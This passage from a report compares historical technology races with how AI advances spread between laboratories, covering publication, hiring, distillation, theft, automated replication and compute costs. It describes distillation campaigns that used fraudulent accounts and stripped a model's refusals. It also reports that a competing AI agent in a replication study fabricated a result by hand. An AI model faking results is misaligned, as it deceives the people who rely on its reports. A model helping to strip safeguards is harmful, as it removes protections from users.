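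Soviet leaders kept quiet about their 1949 nuclear test. Truman could announce it on 23 September because American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion. An AI laboratory that secretly matches a competitor leaves no such trace. DeepMind, for example, had a model better than GPT-3 for a year before outsiders heard of it.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. The United States exploded the first full-scale one on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion on 12 August 1953, but it had a twenty-sixth of the American device's power and got most of that from splitting atoms. The Soviet Union first tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955.

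The American lead was therefore either nine months or about three years, depending on which Soviet bomb counts as a match. Both are shorter than the first lead, probably because the Soviet Union by then had its own uranium, reactors and trained staff. Similarly, rivals responded to ChatGPT faster than to GPT-3 because several of them already had a suitable language model.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to use its monopoly to prevent a nuclear arms race. On 14 June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that the United Nations set up an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would also inspect every country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke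 the rules.

The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned, and the American ones destroyed, before any system of control began. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. It also expected to lose votes in any body where the United States had more allies. The Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm with no reliable way to check that others weren't building bombs in secret.

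In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect. Bostrom writes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war to make it accept the plan.

The proposal came eleven months into the monopoly and stalled with two and a half years remaining. A longer lead would probably not have helped much. The Soviet Union had been working on a bomb since 1942 and had good reason to expect success, so it had little to gain from terms that kept it in second place.

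### Radar and the cavity magnetron

Radar detects distant objects by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. Several countries invented it independently in the mid-1930s, and both Britain and Germany had working systems when they went to war in September 1939. British aircraft carried sets with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, which made it hard to aim a narrow beam. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly

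$$\theta\approx\frac{\lambda}{D}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ the width of the antenna. A beam about six degrees wide needs a 15-metre antenna at a wavelength of 1.5 metres, but only a one-metre antenna at 10 centimetres. An aircraft can carry the smaller one.

Such short waves were hard to produce with enough power. John Randall and Harry Boot managed it at the University of Birmingham on 21 February 1940 with their cavity magnetron, a copper block that has a round chamber in the middle and smaller cavities around it. A magnet makes electrons circle in the chamber. As they pass the openings of the cavities, they produce radio waves inside, much as air blown across the top of a bottle produces a note. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength.

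Britain shared the magnetron within seven months because it had too few factories to exploit it. In September 1940 a mission organised by the scientist Henry Tizard took one to the United States, which was not yet in the war. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories prepared a version for mass production, and a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began designing radars around it. Britain got many more radars in return for giving up its exclusive hold on the magnetron.

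Germany obtained a complete magnetron when a British bomber carrying one in its radar crashed near Rotterdam on the night of 2 February 1943, only days after bombers had started using this type of radar. British officials had argued over whether to fly magnetrons over enemy territory, because the device's solid copper block was likely to survive a crash. Within about a year, German engineers built receivers that could detect the radar's signals. But German night fighters got radars with copied magnetrons only in the last months of the war, about two years after the crash, and only in small numbers.

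The Soviet Union and Japan developed cavity magnetrons without a British sample to copy. The Soviet engineers Alekseev and Malyarov built theirs in 1936 and 1937 and published the design in 1940. In Japan, Shigeru Nakajima and his colleagues had a 10-centimetre magnetron working in 1939, and by 1942 the Japanese navy was testing a ship's radar based on it. So Britain was not the first to have the device. Britain and the United States gained their advantage through a very large effort to make it more powerful and build it into thousands of radars. Similarly, the diffusion model method published in 2015 had little effect until other people developed it.

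### Jet engines and a sale to the Soviet Union

Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry did not keep the patent secret, so anyone could read it. Hans von Ohain seems to have started working on the same idea in Germany without knowing of Whittle's work, and both men had experimental engines running in 1937.

Germany flew a jet aircraft on 27 August 1939, about 21 months before Britain did, but then needed almost five years to turn its prototype into a combat fighter. Both countries first sent jet fighters into action in July 1944, with Germany only days ahead. Its lead had shrunk because building reliable engines in quantity was much harder than making one flight.

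After the war, the Soviet Union copied captured German jet engines, which wore out quickly because Germany had lacked the right metals. Britain had better engines, and in 1946 its government, hoping for good relations with Moscow, allowed Rolls-Royce to sell some to the Soviet Union, including the Nene, one of the most powerful of its day.

Soviet engineers soon copied the Rolls-Royce engines without a licence. They had little trouble measuring and drawing the parts of the Derwent V, a smaller engine, but finding a substitute for a nickel-chromium alloy that kept its shape under stress at high temperatures was much harder. Their first substitute withstood the heat but slowly stretched. Uneven burning also cracked the combustion chambers. They were testing the copy by 31 December 1947.

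The day before, the MiG-15 fighter had first flown. It used the Nene and later a Soviet engine developed from it, entered service in 1949, and outclassed the straight-winged jets of the United States and its allies in the Korean War. One of the first Soviet jet engines not based on a German or British design was ready in 1952. The sale may therefore have saved the Soviet Union up to three years, although its engineers might have designed their own engine sooner if they had not been busy copying.

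Britain had made little use of the Nene engine, so selling it may have seemed a small loss. Rolls-Royce needed government permission to export the engines, and a government with other aims gave it. An AI inventor with a cautious policy could have the same problem if a parent company or government has other aims.

### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other secret messages first had to agree on a secret key, for example by sending a courier. In public-key cryptography, each person has two keys. Anyone can use the published one to lock a message, but only the owner's private one unlocks it. The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman:

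$$c=m^e \bmod n,\qquad m=c^d \bmod n$$

Here $m$ is the message written as a number, $c$ is the encrypted version, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. The public key consists of $n$ and $e$, and the private key is $d$. To make the keys, the owner multiplies two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, then chooses $e$ and $d$ so that $ed$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

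With $p=3$ and $q=11$, $n$ is 33, and $e=3$ and $d=7$ work because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To send the message 4, the sender computes $4^3=64$, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The owner computes $31^7$ and divides by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. An eavesdropper who knows only 33 and 3 has to find the two primes to work out the 7. This is easy for 33, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do it in a reasonable time when the primes have several hundred digits.

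GCHQ, the British agency responsible for codes and code-breaking, invented public-key cryptography before anyone published it. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in November 1973, and a few months later Malcolm Williamson found a way to agree on a secret key in public. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the key-agreement method that Williamson had found. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had developed RSA by April 1977 and published it in a journal the following year. None of them knew of the British work. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had independently found another approach in 1974.

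GCHQ's lead was therefore about three years with either method. It kept its secret for more than two decades, but other people had the same idea independently. The agency seems to have made little use of its discovery in those years, partly because computers were slow. Of the four older technologies, this one most resembles an AI method, because it needed no special materials and a programmer who had read a short description could write a working version.

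### The wider record

According to Bostrom, China was the only producer of silk for over two thousand years, and revealing the method or exporting silkworm eggs was punishable by death. He thinks the gaps between leaders and followers have narrowed as knowledge has travelled faster. He also compares six twentieth-century races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Approximate gap |
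|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Long-range nuclear missile, in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
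| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The median gap is 20 months. In the three shortest races, both countries were already well advanced when one of them succeeded. The gaps also depend on what counts as equal, as Bostrom acknowledges. The first Soviet astronaut orbited the Earth, but the first American one only went up and came down again, and no American reached orbit until ten months after the Soviet flight. For missiles, even which country led depends on the definition. The Soviet Union first flew one over the full range in August 1957, about fifteen months before the United States.

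Ordinary companies' secrets also leak quickly. The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If a product takes three years to develop, rivals will usually know about it long before the launch. Lead times are longer than these figures, because a rival that knows how something works may not yet be able to make it.

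*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long competitors took to start selling a new product after its inventor did. Across 46 major innovations, the average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. ChatGPT had a competitor after three and a half months. That is only one product, but competition in AI seems unusually fast even by recent standards.

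### The five dates

| Date | Atomic bomb | Cavity magnetron | Jet fighter | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal result | 16 July 1945 | 21 February 1940 | 27 August 1939, German test flight | November 1973, GCHQ |
| Disclosure | 6 August 1945, Hiroshima | Captured in February 1943 | January 1944, Allied announcement | 1977, by its rediscoverers |
| First match | 29 August 1949 | Already by 1937, Soviet Union | 15 May 1941, British test flight | April 1977 |
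| First rival deployment | By October 1951 | By 1942, Japanese ship's radar | July 1944, Britain | During the 1980s |
| Wide availability | Never | Decades later, in microwave ovens | Never | 1991, free software |

Almost five years passed between Germany's first jet test flight and Britain's first use of a jet fighter. That gap is a poor measure of Germany's lead, because Germany had no jet fighter in combat for nearly all of that time. A safety-minded inventor could use a similar delay between first test and deployment for more testing, as long as rivals were equally slow.

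### Which conditions hold for software

The need for uranium and large plants kept the number of nuclear powers small even after the basic physics was public. According to Bostrom, the next countries to get the bomb after the Soviet Union were Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Gordin notes that no country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although all the later ones knew a bomb was possible.

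A finished AI program has no such protection. Bostrom points out that it could be especially easy to steal, because a thief could send it over a network or carry it out on a memory stick. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but Groves's experience suggests that an inventor should not rely on a scarce input staying scarce.

Bostrom also argues that a rival who closely watches the leader may still need many months to switch to a better approach. In an online discussion of his chapter, opened by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant objected that a rival with the leader's code could just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit the rival's computers. These delays seem small compared with those of the 1940s, when a copied jet engine needed a new alloy and a captured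 magnetron needed a production line. Someone with stolen weights and enough suitable chips can run the model almost at once, though someone who learns only the method still has to train a model.

Independent discovery threatens a lead in software as much as it did in the older cases. Bostrom suggests a simple model in which each project's finishing date is drawn at random from the same bell curve. If the standard deviation is a year, the winner's average lead over the next project is about 13 or 14 months with two projects, 8 months with five and 6 months with ten. Each additional rival shortens the lead by less than the one before. The model leaves out copying, which would shorten the lead further. It also assumes that everyone is looking for the same thing, whereas only a few people outside the intelligence agencies were working on public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. That may be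 why GCHQ's lead lasted longer than most leads in AI, where many more people follow each promising idea.

Inventors often end their own leads by selling their technology. In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this is normal because a technology is more useful when more people use it. A small group that kept everything to itself would usually fall behind the much larger outside world. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He expects wars to limit such sharing to allies, as happened with the magnetron. Rolls-Royce sold its engines to a country that Britain's allies were fighting in the air a few years later.

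A software company can sell access to its invention without handing it over. OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 over the internet and kept the weights, whereas Rolls-Royce had to ship engines that Soviet engineers could take apart. Selling access protects a lead better than selling the product does, but not completely, as Stanford showed when it trained Alpaca on an OpenAI model's answers.

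## How techniques pass from one laboratory to another

AI laboratories learn each other's techniques from papers and code, from people who change jobs, and by training on the outputs of each other's models. Sometimes the news that something works is enough to get a rival started. A rival can also steal a technique, and AI systems have begun to help rebuild published results. Most of the techniques in the cases since 2012 spread through open publication, so an inventor could gain time by publishing less. The amount of time gained depends on the other channels, which are harder to close.

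### Papers and code

A paper gives rivals the design and the evidence that it works, and code supplies the settings the paper omits. With both available, rivals matched the transformer in five months and AlexNet in thirteen.

The leading companies have since become much less open. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training data. In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its rules on publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI must now wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

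Companies were delaying papers before that, partly for safety reasons. Cottier, who studied how GPT-3 spread, estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner, allowing about three months in each case for testing the model and writing the paper. An OpenAI employee said that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper out of concern about advanced AI, but added that a few months don't really count. The employee also described the strain of waiting while someone else might publish first.

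The four-month delay may have achieved more than that employee thought, if Cottier is right about how far behind other groups were. He guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling results behind it, another group would have taken about six months to build something as capable, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He also guesses that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months.

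A company that stops publishing can't stop others from publishing. The number of new AI papers on the main preprint server rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025, according to Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute. He concludes that rivals now copy breakthroughs within months or even weeks. But most of his examples are methods that their inventors published or models whose weights became public, so they are weak evidence of how long a well-kept secret would last.

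### "Diffusion cascades"

A company can keep a model secret and still lose its lead because other people publish the parts needed to rebuild it. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". Someone releases a tool, which helps someone else train a smaller model and describe how they did it, and each release makes the secret model easier to copy. Cottier used his own judgment to rate how much four kinds of release had contributed to the spread of models like GPT-3, with 5 as the highest rating.

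| What others release | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software for training large models | 5 | Megatron-LM, from Nvidia |
| Details scattered across many papers | 4 | Nvidia's advice on dividing training among thousands of chips |
| Smaller models of similar design | 3 | GPT-2, from OpenAI |
| Collections of training text | 3 | The Pile, from EleutherAI |

OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, so Nvidia's researchers had to work out for themselves how to train models of that size efficiently. Once they published their solution, nobody else needed to repeat the work. A graduate student who had rebuilt GPT-2 said that with Nvidia's code and enough money, a high-school student could do it.

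Smaller versions of a large model helped other laboratories less than one might expect, because those laboratories usually had to train the large model from scratch anyway. The original developers also tended to publish the large model's design even when they withheld its weights, so a small version added little information.

An inventor who wants to slow a cascade has to withhold the training software, the data and the engineering notes as well as the model. Outsiders would at first have no tools made for a new paradigm, but they would already have good software for running neural networks on many chips, and probably published versions of some of the new paradigm's components.

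### People who change jobs

An experienced researcher knows which settings fail, which problems fix themselves and which promising ideas the team has already tried. Little of this knowledge gets into papers. Someone who moves to a competitor takes it along and can use it from the first day. Anthropic's founders, for example, included several people who had led the work on GPT-3.

Researchers often move between laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported high-profile departures from Google DeepMind during a year of delayed models and disputes over defence contracts. Epoch AI notes that researchers also move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, and from universities to the large laboratories. The richest companies can attract people with higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at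 DeepSeek.

A laboratory can sometimes catch up without hiring from the leader. The Modern War Institute cites an analysis of the roughly 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's R1 paper. Nearly all had attended Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. DeepSeek seems to have caught up with o1 in mathematics mostly with people who had never worked at an American laboratory.

*Non-compete clauses* forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce them, with few exceptions. British courts enforce reasonable ones. In 2025, former DeepMind employees told reporters that the company was keeping some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year while still paying them. A year would be a large part of most leads measured so far.

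Companies everywhere can sue over trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. Such suits can discourage people from taking files. They are much less effective against someone who remembers that an approach worked, and a court is unlikely to rule before a lead of a few months has ended.

### The news that it works

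Once a rival knows that something is possible, it knows where to spend its money. The best-documented example is RoseTTAFold, the protein program that a University of Washington group built in the seven months between DeepMind presenting its first AlphaFold 2 results and publishing its paper.

An academic group built RoseTTAFold without the AlphaFold 2 paper and reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On the proteins from the contest that AlphaFold 2 had won, RoseTTAFold's predicted shapes had an average match of 80.3% with the real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. These scores are approximate because Epoch AI read them off a graph. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

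The group also knew from DeepMind's public statements that AlphaFold 2 used attention, compared a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, and used a single network for the whole process from sequences to shape. The group didn't know the exact architecture, the loss or the training tricks. A few general statements like these can rule out most of the wrong approaches.

OpenAI disclosed even less about o1, but rivals already had suitable language models. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own reasoning model working about two weeks after o1 was announced. The rumour is weak evidence, though Epoch AI finds it believable. If it is true, the ten weeks between the announcement and DeepSeek's release overstate how long the strongest rival needed.

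An inventor can delay spread through this channel only by keeping the result itself secret, which is difficult. Cottier points to a magazine article from early 2020 that seems to describe OpenAI's first DALL-E, or early work on it, eleven months before the company announced the model. At least two people at leading laboratories told him that information sometimes leaks between developers.

### Learning from a model's answers

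In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original form of the method, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token:

$$L=-\sum_{t}\sum_{v}p_T(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log p_S(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, $v$ runs over all tokens, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. A rival who uses a chatbot over the internet usually sees only the token the teacher produced. The rival can then set $p_T$ to 1 for that token and 0 for the rest, which turns the formula into ordinary next-token training on the teacher's output. This gives less information per token but still works well.

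DeepSeek tested this by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples total about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train its own base model.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME, contest mathematics | MATH | GPQA, graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
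| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training models on R1's answers worked much better than repeating R1's training on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which reached only 47.0% on the AIME that way. The models trained on R1's answers did best on the easier mathematics test and fell further behind R1 on science, which depends more on knowledge that a small model may not be able to store.

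Epoch AI guesses that distillation can let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The evidence is thin. For example, people preferred GPT-5's answers to those of the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some tests. Epoch AI also expects developers to need their own reinforcement learning for skills that a model has to practise, such as long tasks with software tools.

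### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this through services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning individual accounts achieved little.

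According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which produces the kind of text developers use to train reasoning models. It also had Claude grade answers so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched almost half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic later reported much larger numbers. Lawfare describes Anthropic's letter to American lawmakers about Alibaba. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* give figures from a report Anthropic published in September.

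| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
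| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they may include some of the same exchanges. Exame reports the last figure as a number of "attacks", which presumably means exchanges.

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, and China's Commerce Ministry said accusations of large-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Moonshot has previously denied developing its models this way. When American officials made a similar charge about its Kimi K3 model in July, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some praised the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

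Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the United States to restrict their access to chips, so it has reasons to stress the threat. But three American security agencies also accused six Chinese companies on 8 September, and OpenAI accused Moonshot at the end of the month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Large-scale copying seems likely to have taken place, but how much it helped is much less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of copying in Chinese AI as a whole.

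Companies can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, checking who their customers are and looking for many accounts that send similar requests. Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new defences cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). The same article relays an unverified report from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot then targeted OpenAI. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as hard to stop because the original accounts are legitimate.

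Distillation transfers a model's abilities, but it may not reveal how the inventor built the model. Someone who collected answers from a system with a new architecture could train an ordinary transformer to imitate them without learning what the new architecture was. The imitation might be good enough to sell or to cause harm, but it would probably fail on tasks unlike those in the collected examples. Records of a model's reasoning reveal more than its answers do, because they show the intermediate steps that training produced.

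Anthropic warns that models made by illicit distillation are also unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. The copy's developers choose which of the original's answers to train it on, so they can leave out the refusals. Distillation also doesn't copy filters that run outside the original model.

### Theft

Stealing the weights is the fastest way to get a rival's system, but few such thefts are publicly known. As of late 2022, Cottier knew of no model like GPT-3 that had been stolen or leaked. Two people who had worked on security at Anthropic couldn't think of a real case of model theft, although one knew of an exercise in which Microsoft's own testers had stolen a model by phishing employees. The true number of thefts could be higher, because some may have left no trace.

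Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA weights, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Both cases depended on people who already had access rather than on outside hackers.

In 2024 the research institute RAND described five levels of security for model weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments' top-priority operations. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving very few people access, and limiting how much data can leave. RAND thought the highest level would take years of work and probably help from security agencies. Protecting weights has become harder since models such as Claude Mythos Preview became able to find and exploit unknown flaws.

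Security measures work well for large files such as GPT-3's weights, because a company can notice when someone takes hundreds of gigabytes. A new architecture may fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory, so other laboratories could learn it even if the inventor keeps the weights secure.

### AI systems that rebuild papers

Rebuilding a published result has usually taken skilled people weeks or months, because papers always leave out some details. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can work out the missing details. They made 310 tasks by blacking out individual graphs of results in 100 well-known papers on machine learning and on AI in science, published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent gets the paper without the graph and has to produce the graph by running its own experiment. It has an hour,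 internet access and a seventh of one advanced GPU, so it often has to design a smaller version of the original experiment.

The team trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of the tasks. Faraday, a fairly small model with 27 billion weights, gives instructions to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, which writes the code. The training uses a modified form of DeepSeek's GRPO. Because the tasks have no simple right answer, another AI agent inspects the code and the result and gives a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how well the graph matches, whether the experiment supports the paper's claim and tests it properly, how well Faraday used its computing time, and whether it cheated.

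Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of the 68 tasks kept for testing, all from AI in science. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. It did better than both on the depth of its experiments, reproducing the paper's claim and matching the graph, but only equalled Claude on scientific integrity. In one of the attempts where Faraday led by the widest margin, on a training task, the agent was supposed to let a program improve itself through a long search and then test the result. Faraday ran the search, while the competing agent made up a result and wrote it in by hand.

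The scoring is the weakest part of the study. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the better version's rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The experts agreed with one another only a little more, at 0.30. In another check, the experts preferred Faraday's work to both competitors' in 29 of 41 cases, but the team had picked cases where the judge had scored Faraday far ahead.

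All the agents did worse on recent papers, the ones a rival would most want help with. Falck and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less discussion of these papers in training and that the original experiments needed more computing. In a small trial with up to eight hours and eight GPUs, Faraday still beat Claude on five of eight tasks. This work is far from rebuilding a new frontier model, but it suggests that laboratories will soon be able to test many published ideas cheaply, which would shorten the time between a paper and its first copies. Leaving a few settings out of a paper will protect an inventor less than it did when people had to find them by hand.

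### If the inventor publishes nothing

Suppose the inventor of a new paradigm releases no paper, code or weights, keeps the system inside the company at first, and later sells access to it. The evidence suggests roughly this order of danger:

1. *People who leave or talk.* They can pass on the method itself, including the mistakes to avoid, and no inventor can develop a large system alone. The risk grows with every person who joins the project.
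2. *The news that it works.* A rumour may be enough to make rivals try, and a product launch certainly would be. The news is most dangerous when rivals are already close, as they were with reasoning models. With a truly unfamiliar paradigm, they might spend many months on the wrong ideas.
3. *Theft.* Known cases are rare, but one success could end the lead overnight. If a capable government wants the system, theft moves to first place.
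4. *Other people's publications.* The inventor has no control over these. They seldom give away the secret directly, but they steadily reduce the amount a rival has to work out.
5. *Distillation.* It can't begin until outsiders can use the system. After that it may spread some of the abilities within weeks, probably without the method.
6. *Automated replication.* Agents like Faraday need a paper to work from. A departing employee who wrote down the method could give them one.

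## Computing power as a brake on the spread of new methods

A rival that knows exactly how a new AI system works may still lack the chips or the money to train one. A shortage of computing power was the main obstacle for groups that wanted their own GPT-3. This obstacle shrinks because training a system of a given ability gets cheaper every year. On the usual estimates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget has to wait more than a year before it can afford to match the leader. If the new method is cheap, the rival may not have to wait at all.

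### When a poorer rival can afford it

Suppose the leader spends $C$ on training a system, and the cost of an equally good one falls by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years, it costs $C/g^t$. A rival with only $1/k$ of the leader's budget can pay for it when

$$\frac{C}{g^{t}}=\frac{C}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

For a rival with a tenth of the budget, $\ln k$ is 2.30. If costs fall fourfold a year, $\ln g$ is 1.39 and the wait is 1.66 years, or about 20 months.

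| Rival's budget compared with the leader's | Wait if costs fall fourfold a year | Wait if costs fall eightfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 10 months | 6 months |
| A tenth | 20 months | 13 months |
| A hundredth | 40 months | 27 months |

Each further tenfold gap in funding adds the same wait, so even a huge advantage in money gives the leader a few years at most. The formula covers only the time until the rival can afford the training. The rival must also learn the method, which it can do while it waits for costs to fall, and then carry out the training.

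### How fast costs fall

Costs fall because chips get cheaper and because better software and data reduce the computation needed. According to Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the computation needed for a given ability has recently fallen about threefold a year, and the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Multiplying these rates gives a $g$ of 3.9.

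Other evidence gives a similar number. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, lists three estimates in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year, before counting cheaper chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the cost of training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year.

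For $g$ to be 8, software and data would have to improve about sixfold a year. This is well within the range in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which estimates that the computation needed falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given score on a combined index halved every two months, based on the models that had reached each score with the least compute so far.

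In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, participants disagreed about whether a few unusual models had inflated the result. Three score levels without those models still showed 16- to 26-fold falls per year. One participant thought 60-fold was too high but threefold too low for a follower, because the lower estimates leave out distillation and training after the initial stage. A $g$ of 4 therefore seems reasonable for a rival that must rebuild everything, and 8 or more for one that can use every shortcut.

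### Why observed lags are shorter

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes GLM-5.3, whose cyber abilities were 6 to 7 months behind those of the best closed models in October 2026. The formula gives at least 13 months for a tenfold gap.

One reason for the difference is that the rival's compute grows too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. If a rival's compute grows that fast while the amount it needs to reach a fixed target falls threefold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 12.3 a year, and a tenfold gap closes in 11 months.

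Distillation shortens the wait further, and Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold. If it is threefold, the wait falls from 11 months to about 6, close to the observed lag. The match is partly luck, since a twofold saving would give about 8 months and a fivefold saving about 3.

Leaders also tend to finish training months before they announce anything, so part of the wait for cheaper computing is over before outsiders hear of the result. Some new methods are cheap from the start. DeepSeek needed only 512 chips and just over eight days to add reasoning to a model it already had, so it didn't have to wait for prices to fall.

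### Falling costs help the leader too

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a better system. They write performance as

$$p=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

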